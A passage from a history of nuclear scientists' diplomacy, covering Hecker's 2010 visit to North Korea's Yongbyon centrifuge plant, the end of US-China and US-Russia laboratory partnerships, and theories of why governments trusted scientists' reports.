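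The next day Hecker wrote to Stephen Bosworth and Sung Kim, the two American officials in charge of North Korea policy. His one-page message, *Quick-look heads up about DPRK visit* (Hecker, 2010), describes the centrifuges and the reactor, and attributes to his hosts the number of machines, the capacity and the claim that the plant was running. Reporters had met the group at Beijing airport that morning. Hecker told Bosworth and Kim that he had mentioned only the reactor to them and would not disclose the centrifuges until he had briefed the administration. His public report followed a week later.

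During the visit, a foreign ministry official reminded Hecker of the 2009 announcement. *What I Found in North Korea* (Hecker, 2010) quotes the official as saying that "no one believed us, including you, Dr. Hecker." The disbelief was understandable after years of denials. It also explains why the government wanted an American to come and look, rather than just publishing its own claims.

### What the plant could make

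Washington's main concern was how much bomb material such a plant could produce. That depends on its capacity, which engineers measure in separative work units (SWU), each a fixed amount of isotope separation. A plant can perform a limited number of SWU a year, which it can use to make a lot of slightly enriched uranium or a little highly enriched uranium.

Suppose a plant takes in *F* kilograms of natural uranium and turns out *P* kilograms of product and *W* kilograms of leftovers, called tails. Write *x* for the share of uranium-235 in each. Since no uranium disappears,

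F = P × (x_product − x_tails) / (x_natural − x_tails) and W = F − P

The separative work is

SWU = P × V(x_product) + W × V(x_tails) − F × V(x_natural)

where V(x) = (2x − 1) × ln(x / (1 − x)).

The inputs came from different places:

| Input | Value | Where it came from |
|---|---|---|
| Uranium-235 in natural uranium | 0.711% | Nature |
| Uranium-235 in the reactor fuel | 3.5% | The hosts |
| Uranium-235 in the tails | 0.27% | The hosts |
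| Capacity of the plant | 8,000 SWU a year | The hosts |
| Uranium-235 in bomb material | 90% | Hecker's assumption |

With these figures, each kilogram of reactor fuel takes 7.3 kilograms of natural uranium and 4.6 SWU, so a plant with a capacity of 8,000 SWU a year could make about 1,700 kilograms of fuel a year. Hecker's slightly higher figure of 2 tonnes would correspond to fuel enriched to about 3.2 per cent, within the range of 2.2 to 4 per cent that the engineer said he was aiming for. Each kilogram of bomb material takes about 202 SWU, so the same plant could make about 40 kilograms a year if its operators rearranged the cascades. That is enough for between one and two bombs a year by the IAEA's yardstick of 25 kilograms a bomb.

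Almost everything here depends on what the North Korean hosts said, and the plant's output is proportional to its capacity. If the true capacity was 4,000 SWU, the plant could make only 20 kilograms of bomb material a year.

Some of the hosts' claims can be checked against what the visitors saw. The hosts said each of the two halls held 1,000 centrifuges in three double rows, or about 167 in each single row. In a hall 50 metres long, that leaves 30 centimetres for each machine, enough for the closely spaced casings, which Hecker had estimated at 20 centimetres across. The length of the halls also came from the hosts, but satellite images showed a building about 120 metres long, which is enough for both. The claimed capacity works out at 4 SWU a year for each centrifuge, which Hecker thought reasonable for a P-2 machine.

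The reactor's timetable fits less well. Its first load required 4 tonnes of fuel. A plant that started in November 2010 and produced 1.7 tonnes of enriched uranium a year would have needed until early 2013 to make enough, so the reactor could hardly have started in 2012 even if the builders had finished on time.

None of these checks could show that the rotors were spinning, or what the gas in them contained. North Korea had no instruments or inspectors on the site, though Hecker wrote that either could easily determine whether the plant was making reactor fuel or bomb material.

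### The visitor as messenger

Critics of such visits object that the host decides what the visitor sees and then benefits when a respected foreigner describes it. Hecker largely agreed. In *Return trip to North Korea* (Hecker, 2010), a talk he gave 11 days after seeing the centrifuges, a slide about his first six trips reads, "They had a specific message for each visit." On the next slides, he wrote that he did not really know why North Korea had shown him the plant, but he offered some guesses, including that the reactor gave North Korea a cover story for admitting to enrichment.

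He answered the objection in a 2011 article for the American Physical Society. He pointed out that North Korea had shown him the plant because it wanted the world to know about it, and that he had not discovered a secret plant, contrary to some news reports. He said the North Koreans had chosen his group because, after years of unofficial visits, they trusted it to report accurately.

This is a good answer to the charge that he was a dupe. A gullible visitor would have been of little use to North Korea, because nobody in Washington would have believed him. But it does not address the problem of selection, since an accurate report can still mislead if the host chose what the visitor could report on.

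North Korea's refusals give some idea of what it was choosing to hide. It would not show Hecker the waste tanks in 2004, the factory with the aluminium tubes in 2008, or the place where it made uranium gas for its centrifuges in 2010. A specialist with samples from those places might have worked out how much material North Korea had made, and when. North Korea wanted to look capable, and what it did show him mostly indicated what it could do.

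Hecker's best defence is that he inferred more from the tour than his hosts showed him. They wanted him to see a new plant that would make fuel for a power station. Because he knew how long centrifuges take to develop, he concluded that North Korea must have built and tested them earlier at another, undisclosed site. Such a site would almost certainly have been for bomb material, because until 2009 North Korea had no reactor plans of its own that required enriched uranium. In the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, Hecker (2010) suspected that North Korea might have intended him to draw this conclusion. It must have known that nobody would believe the dates it gave, so the tour may have been a hint that it had a second route to the bomb.

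### What later evidence confirmed

Most analysts, including Hecker, had underestimated North Korea's centrifuge programme. That October, David Albright and Paul Brannan of the Institute for Science and International Security in Washington had concluded from North Korea's purchases abroad that it could build at least a pilot plant, though they doubted that the evidence pointed to one with 3,000 centrifuges. Hecker, who was more sceptical, had expected a small research facility. The CIA had come closer in 2002, when it estimated that North Korea could be making enough enriched uranium for two bombs a year by mid-decade, but by 2007 it had retreated from that view.

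The building had a bright blue roof and stood in the middle of the country's most closely watched nuclear site, where American technicians had worked until April 2009. Even with satellite images, none of the experts knew what was inside until North Korea invited three of them to look. Hecker concluded that a similar plant elsewhere would be very hard to find.

Officials in Washington did not dispute what he had seen. Bosworth, who was in Seoul when the news came out, called it provocative but said it was neither a crisis nor a surprise.

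According to North Korean Economy Watch's *Yongbyon Development Page*, Albright's institute reported in April 2015 that satellite images from the previous winter showed the centrifuge plant had operated. This supports the claim Hecker had been unable to confirm, although it does not show that the machines were already running when he visited.

The same images suggested that the old plutonium reactor might be operating again at low power or intermittently. In 2010 Hecker had thought that North Korea was ready to give that reactor up, but he warned that it could restart within about six months if the leadership changed its mind. His technical estimate has proved more accurate than his reading of the leadership. He was also right to doubt the planned date for the new reactor. In December 2023, 11 years after that date, the IAEA first reported signs that the new reactor had started up.

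North Korea eventually provided the best evidence for a second enrichment site. In September 2024 its state media published photographs of its leader, Kim Jong Un, walking between long rows of centrifuges in what they described as a plant producing weapons-grade material. In March 2025 Rafael Grossi, the head of the IAEA, spoke of undeclared enrichment plants at Yongbyon and Kangson, near Pyongyang. The photographs came from a government with an interest in looking strong, and they could not show whether the second plant had existed in 2010. Still, few people doubted North Korea's claim, although this time the government had not asked a foreign scientist to confirm it.

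Hecker's findings have lost some of their caveats in the retelling. The website for *Hinge Points* now says that he saw a plant for highly enriched uranium in 2010. In his report that November, he wrote that his hosts said they were making reactor fuel, that the plant appeared to be designed for that purpose, and that he could not confirm what it was producing.

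## How governments ended the partnerships, 1998–2026

On the way home from Yongbyon in January 2004, Siegfried Hecker stopped in Beijing to see Hu Side, whom he had met in 1994, the year Hu became head of China's nuclear weapons laboratory. Both men wanted their laboratories to work together again but could not arrange it, because contact had broken off in 1999 after a congressional committee accused China of stealing American warhead designs. The American partnership with Russia's laboratories lasted longer, but the two governments had ended most of it by the end of 2014.

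### Guests at the Chinese test site

The Chinese contacts grew out of a friendship between Yang Fujia, a nuclear physicist at Fudan University in Shanghai, and Ray Nix, who later joined Los Alamos. The two had worked together in Copenhagen in the 1960s. According to Hecker (2026), in *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation*, Yang visited Los Alamos in 1978 and spent the next 16 years introducing its staff to China's bomb designers. In 1982 Yang got Harold Agnew, a former director of Los Alamos, into the test site at Lop Nur, where no Westerner had been. Agnew told his hosts he was interested in geology, picked up some rock cores and gave them to Los Alamos to analyse.

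American analysts wanted rock from Lop Nur to calibrate their yield estimates, the same reason they had wanted data from Semipalatinsk. A second American group toured the site in 1990. Three of its five members were connected with intelligence work, and their hosts apparently knew this. In a history of these contacts for the *Foreign Service Journal*, Pan writes that what the visitors learned about the rock and tunnel depth later helped the United States estimate Chinese yields more precisely.

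Hecker visited the weapons laboratory, the China Academy of Engineering Physics, in October 1994. He found its scientists candid, even about the Tiananmen Square protests. They told him they needed a few more nuclear tests to make their weapons safer. He did not know that they carried out a test that same week, while Hu was hosting him. Hui Zhang, a Harvard researcher, has since concluded that this test helped China develop missiles that carry several warheads. The scientists had told Hecker the truth, since China did test a safer explosive in 1996, but they had left out a reason that mattered more to Washington.

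Hecker hoped for a programme with China like the Russian one, but got a much smaller one. Prindle (1998), who worked on it as a project manager at Sandia, the third American weapons laboratory, describes it in *The U.S.-China Lab-to-Lab Technical Exchange Program*. Officials from six American agencies oversaw the work and mostly limited it to arms control and the security of nuclear material. The United States sent China no money. The workshops began in 1996. For one on export controls, 18 Chinese weapons scientists travelled 28 hours to Beijing. In June 1998 the two sides demonstrated sensors, alarms and accounting software at a civilian nuclear institute near Beijing.

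The Chinese also turned down some proposals. In 1996 the Americans suggested recording mining explosions in both countries so that monitors could learn to tell them from nuclear tests. The institute that had run China's tests refused because the recordings might help someone work out the yields of those tests. The worry was reasonable, given what American seismologists had learned from chemical explosions in Kazakhstan.

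### What the Cox committee alleged

In June 1998 the House of Representatives set up a committee under Christopher Cox, a California Republican, to investigate whether American satellite companies had helped China improve its missiles. That October the committee extended its inquiry to the weapons laboratories. In 1995 an informant had walked into a CIA office in Taiwan with evidence that China had details of the W88, a compact warhead carried on American submarines. The committee concluded that China had stolen design information on the most advanced American warheads, and it released its public report in May 1999.

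*The Cox Report and the US-China Arms Control Technical Exchange Program* (Di Capua, 1999) quotes the committee's argument that visits let Chinese scientists meet American weapons designers outside the official sessions, which made it easier to target the designers for secrets. Di Capua, who handled Chinese affairs in Livermore's arms control group, replied that the laboratories had recognised this risk from the start and taken precautions, which the committee never discussed. He was defending his own programme, but it is hard to judge a risk without looking at the precautions. Even so, a rule about what scientists may discuss in a meeting does little to stop someone from approaching one of them months later.

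The fullest rebuttal came from Stanford. Johnston, Panofsky and colleagues (1999), in *The Cox Committee Report*, objected that the committee offered no public evidence for most of the alleged thefts beyond an informant with some data on one warhead, though they acknowledged that some of its evidence might still be secret. They also objected that the committee had not tried to separate what China stole from what it learned from open publications or worked out for itself. They thought it extremely unlikely that stolen information could give China a new generation of weapons without further nuclear tests. These critics had interests as well, because Wolfgang Panofsky had built scientific ties with China since the 1970s and their editor, Michael May, had directed Livermore.

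The most balanced assessment came from a panel under Admiral David Jeremiah, which reported to the director of central intelligence in April 1999. It found that China had obtained secret warhead information by espionage, including at least the basic design of the W88, and that this had probably sped up its later work. The panel thought China had more likely used the information to guide its own designs than to copy American ones. It could not tell how much China owed to spies and how much to conferences, publications, leaks or its own research.

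The laboratory programme cannot have been the source of the informant's material, since the informant appeared in 1995 and the workshops began a year later. The earlier visits, from 1978 onwards, are harder to rule out. The committee complained that the government had never properly weighed the risks of scientific exchanges against the benefits. Panofsky argued in *Assessing the Cost vs. Benefit Of U.S.-Chinese Scientific Cooperation* that the committee had not done so properly either. The Jeremiah panel had recommended a separate assessment of the laboratory contacts and pointed to their possible value for nuclear safety, but by then few people in Congress were interested.

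### The Wen Ho Lee case

On 6 March 1999 the *New York Times* reported that China had stolen nuclear secrets from Los Alamos and that the FBI suspected a Chinese American scientist there. Two days later the government announced that it had fired him, and officials identified him as Wen Ho Lee, who was born in Taiwan. Prosecutors indicted Lee that December for mishandling nuclear weapons information, but not for espionage (Congressional Research Service, 2000). They persuaded a judge that releasing him would threaten the nuclear balance, and he spent about nine months in solitary confinement. In September 2000 he pleaded guilty to one count, and the judge apologised to him. By then the FBI's search for the leak had shifted largely to missile secrets and to the Pentagon and its contractors.

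The newspaper later admitted that its coverage had fallen short of its standards. Hecker, who directed Los Alamos until 1997, calls Lee's security violations egregious and says they went on for years while the FBI was supposedly watching. But he says nobody has ever proved the accusations of Chinese espionage at the laboratory.

Six agencies had overseen the exchange programme, but this gave it little protection. The Russian partnership, which had far more money and looser supervision, survived the scandal.

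### A letter that Washington would not write

After the Cox Report, the Chinese government cut off contact with the American laboratories. When Hecker met Hu in 2004, Hu told him that General Qian Shaojun, who ran China's nuclear weapons research and production, wanted a letter before contact resumed. The letter had to come from a senior American official and state that the past cooperation had been legal and mutually beneficial.

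Linton Brooks, who headed the American agency in charge of the laboratories, favoured resuming. His colleagues in the Bush administration would agree to "legal" but not to "mutually beneficial", because the Cox Report had convinced too many of them that only China had gained. After several attempts, he told Hecker that the Chinese would have to get over it.

Hu explained why Qian would not agree to a letter that avoided the word "beneficial". The Chinese public had known little about the country's bomb designers until the Cox Report, after which many people, including some of the designers' friends and family, believed that the designers had copied American work. The government tried to help by holding a gala and giving the designers medals. Hu and Qian had themselves suffered from the accusation, and a letter without the word would have seemed to confirm it.

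Americans who opposed resuming the exchanges with China also had serious arguments. In Nextgov's *U.S.-China Nuclear Security Exchanges Hampered by Lingering Suspicions* (2014), Michael Auslin of the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, called them a likely "Trojan Horse". He objected especially to a proposal to let Chinese specialists watch mock attacks on American civilian nuclear sites, which could show them how the guards would respond to a real attack.

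Hecker's account unintentionally strengthens that side of the argument. He thinks Chinese visitors cared less about particular American weapons than about how American laboratories trained people and tied their computer codes to experiments. The Chinese academy later rebuilt itself in a similar way. None of that knowledge is secret, so the laboratories' controls would not have kept it in. But the academy did most of the rebuilding after 1999, without American help, when the United States could no longer send anyone to see it. Russia's weapons laboratories had begun working with the academy by 1993 and were still doing so in 2020, when the academy sent them medical supplies during the pandemic.

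### Moscow declines further help

Russian secrecy laws had been keeping American teams out of many weapons buildings since the late 1990s. Dvorkin (2015), a Russian arms expert, recalls that Republicans in Washington wanted to cut back the Nunn–Lugar programme during George W. Bush's first term, arguing that Russia was spending heavily on modernising its nuclear weapons. This was a fair objection, since Russia could spend more of its own money on missiles if the United States paid for its fences.

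The Nunn–Lugar agreement with Russia expired in June 2013. The narrower agreement that followed allowed work with Rosatom, the state nuclear corporation, but ended work with the defence ministry, according to Arms Control Today's *White House Reviewing Nuclear Budget* (2015). By then, the Americans had finished substantial improvements at warhead sites. Matthew Bunn of Harvard points out in the Belfer Center's *Rebuilding U.S.-Russian Nuclear Security Cooperation* that much of the training, testing and maintenance planned for afterwards never took place.

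After the Ukraine crisis began in February 2014, both governments stopped their weapons scientists from meeting or attending each other's conferences. They also disagreed about what the scientists should work on. Hecker explains in the closing chapter of *Doomed to Cooperate* that Washington was willing to go on securing nuclear material but withheld approval for the joint science and nuclear energy work that Moscow wanted, while Moscow no longer wanted help with security. Each government treated what the other wanted as a favour. Their positions had been almost the reverse in 1992. Hecker had met the same mismatch in Beijing, where Hu, who was more interested in basic science, told him that only about 100 of the academy's 20,000 employees worked on securing nuclear material and related matters.

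In December 2014 Russian officials told their American counterparts in Moscow that they were ending the work with Rosatom, which left security improvements at eight sites unfinished. Congress voted the same month to withhold the $92.3 million that the Energy Department had requested for securing material in Russia. Bunn told PRI (2015), the American public radio network, that Russian leaders could no longer, for political reasons, present their country as too weak to manage its own material. Rosatom said it would cooperate again on equal terms, and the Energy Department said that Russia would pay for the remaining work itself. Russia had the money by then, but Americans would not be there to check that the work was done.

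Some work continued at first, including at the Kurchatov Institute in Moscow, which Rosatom did not control. In October 2016 Russia suspended agreements on disposing of surplus plutonium and on nuclear research, and ended one on converting research reactors to safer fuel. Hecker protested in *Nuclear cooperation essential* that isolation "invites catastrophe". *Doomed to Cooperate with the Nuclear Competition* (Arms Control Wonk, 2018), by the veteran arms control analyst Michael Krepon, suggested reviving the laboratory ties with a new joint verification experiment. Neither government took up the idea.

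Little laboratory work was therefore left to cancel when Russia launched its full invasion of Ukraine in February 2022. The main remaining channel was an official one, the New START treaty. Signed in 2010, it limited each country to 1,550 deployed long-range warheads and let inspectors visit the other side's bases. The pandemic halted those visits in 2020. In August 2022 Russia refused to resume them, and the following February it suspended its participation in the treaty. The two governments let the treaty expire in February 2026.

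### Prison for treason

Russian scientists now have good reason to avoid foreigners. On 5 May 2026 a court in Novosibirsk convicted Valery Zvegintsev and Vladislav Galkin, who worked on hypersonic flight, of treason and sentenced them to 12 and a half years. Their appeal opened in October behind closed doors because the case files are secret, and the judges adjourned it so that doctors could examine Galkin (Kommersant, 2026). His relatives say he has an illness that should legally keep him out of prison. In July a Moscow judge ordered a space researcher held before trial on the same charge. *Moscow Judge Orders Detention of Space Researcher on Treason Allegations* (The Moscow Times, 2026) describes the case as the latest in a string of prosecutions of scientists.

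These cases do not concern the old nuclear partnerships. Because the evidence is secret, outsiders cannot judge whether the accused gave anything away. Colleagues of the accused cannot judge this either, so they cannot easily tell which contacts are safe. A Russian scientist who still meets Americans probably has official approval, and an American would have to wonder how freely that person could speak.

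The Chinese government also severely limited foreign travel after 2013 for scientists who took part in Hecker's workshops at Stanford, so he moved the meetings to Stanford's centre at Peking University. A recent congressional report, *Containment Breach*, accuses the US Energy Department of letting China exploit its research. Hecker thinks it sounds alarmingly like the Cox Report.

### Vaults, software and old friends

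The Americans spent $309 million on a storage vault in Russia for plutonium and highly enriched uranium, with walls 23 feet (seven metres) thick, according to an editorial in the Press Herald, a newspaper in Maine. The concrete is probably the most durable thing they left there. The walls will stand whether or not the two countries cooperate, but alarms and radiation detectors need upkeep.

Some of the shared methods also survived. In the 1990s Russian experts found that accounting software supplied by the United States had a serious bug that could make nuclear material disappear from the records. Bunn notes that the discovery helped both countries. In China, the civilian nuclear institute kept working with the Americans after 1999 and passed some of what it learned to the weapons laboratory. Before the 2008 Olympics, American and Chinese specialists improved security at 11 facilities that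 held radioactive sources. Hecker believes all this made China's weapons sites safer as well, but he admits that he lost the direct contact he would have needed to check.

The friendships remained useful for years. After each of his trips to North Korea, Hecker saw Hu and his colleagues. He could tell them what he had seen at Yongbyon, and they could compare it with the early years of China's bomb programme. Both sides passed what they learned to their governments.

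Friendships do not pass automatically to the next generation, though. A scientist who was 40 when the Chinese exchanges began in 1994 is 72 now, and Yang Fujia died in 2022. In 2016 Hecker wrote that the goodwill between the American and Russian laboratories still existed but needed nurturing, and the governments have done almost nothing to nurture it since. Hecker made sure to bring younger specialists from both countries to the workshops in Beijing, which continued until 2022.

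By July 2026 he was describing military and technical cooperation between the United States and China on nuclear matters as essentially nonexistent. A little unofficial dialogue continues. That month the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) and two Chinese organisations brought experts together for two days at a nuclear security training centre outside Beijing, which the American and Chinese governments had opened jointly ten years earlier.

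## Why the scientists were believed

Many friendships between weapons scientists outlasted the programmes that produced them, which suggests that trust between scientists was not enough to persuade governments. Since 1992 scholars of international relations have offered four main explanations of why governments sometimes accepted what scientists told them, and each fits part of the record.

A scientist who vouches for something may be addressing a colleague from the rival state, their own government or the rival government, and convincing one does not mean convincing the others. In 1986 Velikhov's committee of Soviet scientists published a book arguing that cheap countermeasures would defeat a space-based missile defence. Its members worked from American publications and from rough calculations that any physicist could repeat. According to von Hippel, the committee had a negligible direct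 effect on the American debate, but it helped persuade Gorbachev not to build such a defence himself. Some Soviet citizens wrote letters demanding that the state prosecute the committee for revealing how their country would beat the American system.

### Experts who weigh evidence the same way

*Introduction* (Haas, 1992), the opening article of a journal issue on epistemic communities, defines them as networks of professionals with recognised expertise who share values, beliefs about cause and effect, tests for deciding whether a claim is valid, and a policy they want to advance. Leaders turn to these networks when they face a problem they do not understand, often after a shock. If experts in two countries weigh evidence alike, they will give their governments compatible advice, and the governments may adopt compatible policies.

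The best evidence for this comes from the 1972 treaty on missile defence. *The emergence of cooperation* (Adler, 1992) traces the treaty's central idea to a group of American experts. The American government adopted the idea as its basis for negotiation, and it spread to Moscow. Soviet participants in the early discussions had held that defence was good and offence was bad, and the Americans gradually persuaded them otherwise.

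Von Hippel saw the advantage of a common language in April 1986, when he and a group of parliamentarians met the Soviet foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze. They had tea, each side made a polite statement, and the visitors left. At the meeting with Velikhov that led to the seismic stations, the two sides began exchanging ideas immediately. "You scientists can talk to each other!" one of the parliamentarians said in wonder as they drove away.

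But the policy goal that unites such a group also gives outsiders good reason to doubt its members. The historian Kai-Henrik Barth calls the scientists of the 1980s arms control advocates in the subtitle of *Catalysts of Change* (2006), and the description fits the signatories of the 1986 agreement, who wanted a test ban before they had recorded anything. According to Haas, an epistemic community differs from an ordinary interest group in that its members would withdraw from the policy debate if new evidence undermined their beliefs about causes.

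That test works for colleagues, who can see why somebody changed their mind. It can fail badly with a rival government. Haas would count a willingness to revise as a sign of good faith, but when the American delegation in Geneva revised its estimates in 1958, the Soviet government took the revision as a trick.

### Allies who can reach the leader

Evangelista's *Unarmed Forces* (1999) offers a different explanation, based on how governments work. It uses Russian archives and interviews to study how scientists, doctors and peace activists affected Soviet policy. He concluded that they at times played a crucial role, because they supplied information and ideas to a closed society and strengthened the case for moderate policies over hard-line ones. Outsiders have few ways to influence a closed state, but an idea that reaches its leaders can become policy quickly.

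In December 1984 the Communist Party's Central Committee invited Velikhov to accompany Gorbachev on a trip to Britain. Velikhov became a close adviser to Gorbachev, who took power three months after the trip. Evangelista (2023) noted in *Transnational Nuclear Arms Control during the Cold War* that American scientists had no equivalent route, since they had to compete with many other groups for a president's attention.

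Evangelista (1995) pointed out in *The paradox of state strength* that when the Soviet system loosened after 1989, activists and scientists were freer to promote their policies but less able to get them carried out. Scientists from the American laboratories later met the same problem in Russia, where their friends at Sarov could not open a plutonium building to them.

The pattern has at least one large exception. At a workshop in Washington in October 1991, Thomas Neff, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, suggested to Viktor Mikhailov that Moscow dilute the uranium from its surplus warheads and sell it as reactor fuel. Von Hippel, Sagdeev and Cochran (2026) report in *How Soviet and US scientists helped end the Cold War nuclear arms race* that the resulting deal used up 500 tons of weapons-grade uranium between 1993 and 2013 and supplied about half the fuel for American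 reactors. Neff had reached the right official, as Evangelista's explanation would require, but the roughly $17 billion in sales was also a strong reason to agree. The Americans also needed little trust in the product, since a buyer can test uranium on delivery.

Access explains how advice got to Gorbachev. It doesn't explain why anyone in Washington should have believed what came out of Kazakhstan.

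### Signals that a cheat would not send

Andrew Kydd looked at the question from the doubting government's side in an article (2000) and then in his book *Trust and Mistrust in International Relations* (2005). He argued in the article that a state can reassure a rival by taking a risk, provided trustworthy states are more willing than untrustworthy ones to take risks for the sake of cooperation.

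As a simplified example with invented numbers, suppose a rival's trust is worth 5 points to any government. An honest government that lets foreign seismologists in loses 3 points through lost secrecy and complaints from its generals. A government planning to test in secret would lose 9, because the instruments would probably detect the tests. The honest government would gain 2 points overall, so it opens the site, while the cheat would lose 4 and keeps it closed. If both governments would lose only 1 point by taking a step, both would take it, and the rival would learn nothing from it.

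American officials had dismissed Gorbachev's nuclear test moratorium as an easy gesture. American instruments at seismic stations near the test site were harder to dismiss, and von Hippel judged that the stations probably had more political effect than the moratorium.

Kydd's theory concerns risks taken by states, not individuals. Velikhov may have risked more than anyone else in this history by acting ahead of the Politburo, but members of Congress did not know he had done this when they voted in August 1986. They could see only that the Soviet state had let Americans in.

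When Yoder and Haynes (2020) tested Kydd's model in laboratory experiments, they noted that there was little empirical work on how states reassure each other. In real cases, a government also has to estimate how much the other side gave up or risked by making a gesture, and a suspicious government will underestimate this.

### Bonds between two people

In *Power, interests and trust* (1999), Forsberg argued that the end of the Cold War can be told as a story of growing trust. Nicholas Wheeler developed the personal side of that idea in *Trusting Enemies* (2018), which is mainly about national leaders. In his account, leaders who meet face to face can form a bond that makes each better able to recognise when the other's gesture is peaceful. Wheeler's explanation fills a gap in Kydd's, because the recipient of a costly signal still has to interpret it.

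The Arms Control Association's *Physicists Built the Bomb, Urged Restraint Too* calls personal relationships between scientists essential to progress. The best evidence is in the participants' stories, such as those in *Frank von Hippel Oral History*. Velikhov wore a Princeton tie when he met the American visitors at the airport in 1983. Princeton was the centre of American fusion research, and fusion was the most open field of physics because nobody expected to make money from it soon. Velikhov and his deputy, Roald Sagdeev, were both fusion physicists who spoke good English and had travelled.

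The group flew on to Tbilisi, where the foreign minister's son arrived with television cameras. Jeremy Stone, who ran the Federation of American Scientists, feared the Soviet side would use the visit for propaganda, so he had von Hippel ask Velikhov to stop the filming. The cameras went away. A host who mainly wanted propaganda would have kept them, so this small favour gave the Americans better evidence of Velikhov's motives than good manners alone could have.

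Mikhailov went to the Moscow workshop of May 1986 more or less incognito. Von Hippel thinks he was there to protect the weapons complex from monitors who came too close. In about 1993, von Hippel walked into a meeting between Mikhailov, then Russia's atomic energy minister, and the American energy secretary. Mikhailov said something to the effect that now he knew they could do business. Perhaps he liked von Hippel, but he had also had seven years to see how the people around von Hippel behaved, and a cautious man could have relied on that record without liking him.

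### How far a report should move a listener

The four explanations are easier to compare with a small model of belief. Odds are the chance that a claim is true divided by the chance that it is false, so a claim with a 50 per cent chance has odds of 1. When a report arrives, the listener should multiply:

odds after = odds before × (chance of the report if the claim is true) / (chance of the report if the claim is false)

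Suppose a host says it has stopped making bomb material at a site, and the listener thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that this is true. An honest scientist takes a guided tour and reports no sign of production. If the claim is true, the chance of that report is 95 per cent. If it is false, the host has a 60 per cent chance of hiding the work from the scientist. The listener multiplies the odds that the claim is true by 0.95 / 0.60, or about 1.6, which raises its probability to 61 per cent.

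If the scientist then brings instruments that miss real production only 5 per cent of the time, the odds rise by a factor of 0.95 / 0.05, or 19, and the chance rises to 95 per cent.

The listener may also doubt the scientist's honesty. Call the chance that the scientist is honest *h*, and assume that a dishonest one would report no production whatever the truth. Then the multiplier becomes

(0.95*h* + 1 − *h*) / (*f h* + 1 − *h*)

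where *f* is the chance that an honest witness is fooled, 0.60 on the tour and 0.05 with instruments.

| Chance that the witness is honest | Belief after a guided tour | Belief after a measurement |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 55% | 65% |
| 80% | 59% | 80% |
| 100% | 61% | 95% |

The numbers are invented, but the pattern does not depend much on them. Whether the listener trusts the witness matters a great deal after a good measurement but hardly at all after a guided tour, because even an honest witness may have seen a staged site. Friendship and instruments therefore complement each other, since knowing that the person reading an instrument is honest is more useful when the instrument is better. Trust matters less if the witness brings home recordings that other people can examine, as the seismologists did.

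A listener's initial belief matters too. Someone who gave the host's claim only a 10 per cent chance would raise that to 15 per cent after an honest witness's tour and to 68 per cent after the measurement. Sending a second visitor on the same tour would add little, since whatever fooled the first would probably fool the second.

Staging also works better for some claims than for others. A host can empty a room before visitors arrive, but it cannot easily produce a hall of 2,000 centrifuges that it does not have. Hecker could therefore establish without instruments in 2010 that North Korea had a large centrifuge plant, but not whether it was running. Visitors to the Krasnoyarsk radar could likewise see that the spacing of its receivers suited a wavelength too long for guiding interceptors, and a host could not have rearranged a building that size for one visit.

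### The cases compared

| Case | Who vouched, and to whom | For what | What others could check | What the person risked | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kyrgyz explosion, 1960 | Soviet delegation, to American experts | The strength of the seismic signal | Almost nothing | Little | Albert Latter rejected a figure that later seismology supports |
| Missile defence, 1964–72 | Artsimovich and Millionshchikov, to Soviet leaders | That defences would feed the arms race | The whole argument | Standing at home | A treaty |
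| Kazakh stations, 1986–88 | Velikhov, to Gorbachev; American seismologists, to Congress | That monitoring was safe for Moscow and that it worked | The recordings | For Velikhov, his position or worse | A House vote; the administration unmoved |
| Joint nuclear tests, 1988 | Weapons scientists, to their own governments | The yield of two explosions | Each side's own readings | Little, since they had orders | Rules for the 1974 treaty |
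| Krasnoyarsk radar, 1987 | American visitors, to Congress and the press | What the radar was for | Its place and structure | Reputation | Washington still called it a violation, and Moscow agreed in 1989 |
| Sary Shagan lasers, 1989 | American visitors, to weapons experts at home | That the lasers were weak | Photographs | Reputation | The experts agreed |
| Russian laboratories, from 1992 | Laboratory directors, to their own governments | That the partner would keep its word | Delivered equipment, but few plutonium buildings | Careers | A fast start, then closed doors |
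| Yongbyon, 2004 and 2010 | Hecker, to American officials | What he had seen | His reasoning and some satellite images | Reputation | Officials accepted the sightings |

To settle disputed facts, governments in these cases relied mainly on their own people, who had gone to look or could redo the work themselves, rather than on the word of a rival's scientist. Congress listened to American seismologists, and the Senate to Hecker. The Soviet leadership heard the American case against missile defence from two of its own academicians. The Soviet delegation of 1960 had no such intermediary and no evidence to hand over, so it failed to get its figure accepted, although the figure was probably right.

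Trust between scientists from rival states had a different role, which was to give visitors access. Americans got to Kazakhstan because Velikhov trusted them, and Hecker got to Yongbyon because of John Lewis's years of patience. The effect of their visits depended on how credible they were at home and on what they brought back.

The two jobs can call for different people. A host looking for a useful contact may prefer someone close to power. American members of the Pugwash conferences sometimes kept in touch with the White House to raise their standing with foreign colleagues, according to *Article Review Forum No. 852* (Evangelista, Clavarino and colleagues, 2019), a set of reviews of recent histories of Pugwash. But a public that doubts its own government may prefer a witness without such ties.

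Scientists who took greater personal risks did not consistently get better results. Velikhov risked a great deal, but the Reagan administration did not change its position. The weapons scientists of 1988 were following orders, yet negotiators used their measurements to work out a treaty's rules. Eight cases are far too few to prove that evidence matters more than courage, especially since relations between the two countries improved so much between 1986 and 1990. But listeners can learn something from a scientist's risk only if they know about it.

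### Leaders who pick their experts

One objection is that the scientists persuaded nobody, because leaders had already decided what to do and then found experts to agree with them. Haas accepted that leaders may consult experts to justify a policy they already want, and may blame the experts if it goes wrong.

Politicians in Washington preferred the scientists whose views suited their policies. The Reagan administration wanted to go on testing and preferred the seismologists who suspected Soviet cheating, while the House members who wanted a halt preferred the ones who had a seismogram from Kazakhstan. Amramina and Pilipenko, citing Barth, write that the stations also gave Gorbachev a chance to show Washington that the new Soviet leadership was serious about arms control.

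An expert's endorsement is weaker evidence when a leader has picked the expert for agreeing. Suppose each expert endorses a true claim four times in five and a false one once in five. The endorsement of one expert chosen at random multiplies the odds that the claim is true by four. Now suppose a leader asks up to five experts, who judge independently, stopping when one agrees. The leader will find an endorsement for a false claim about 67 per cent of the time and for a true claim almost always, so the endorsement multiplies the odds by only about 1.5. An outsider who does not know how many experts the leader asked should treat the endorsement as weak.

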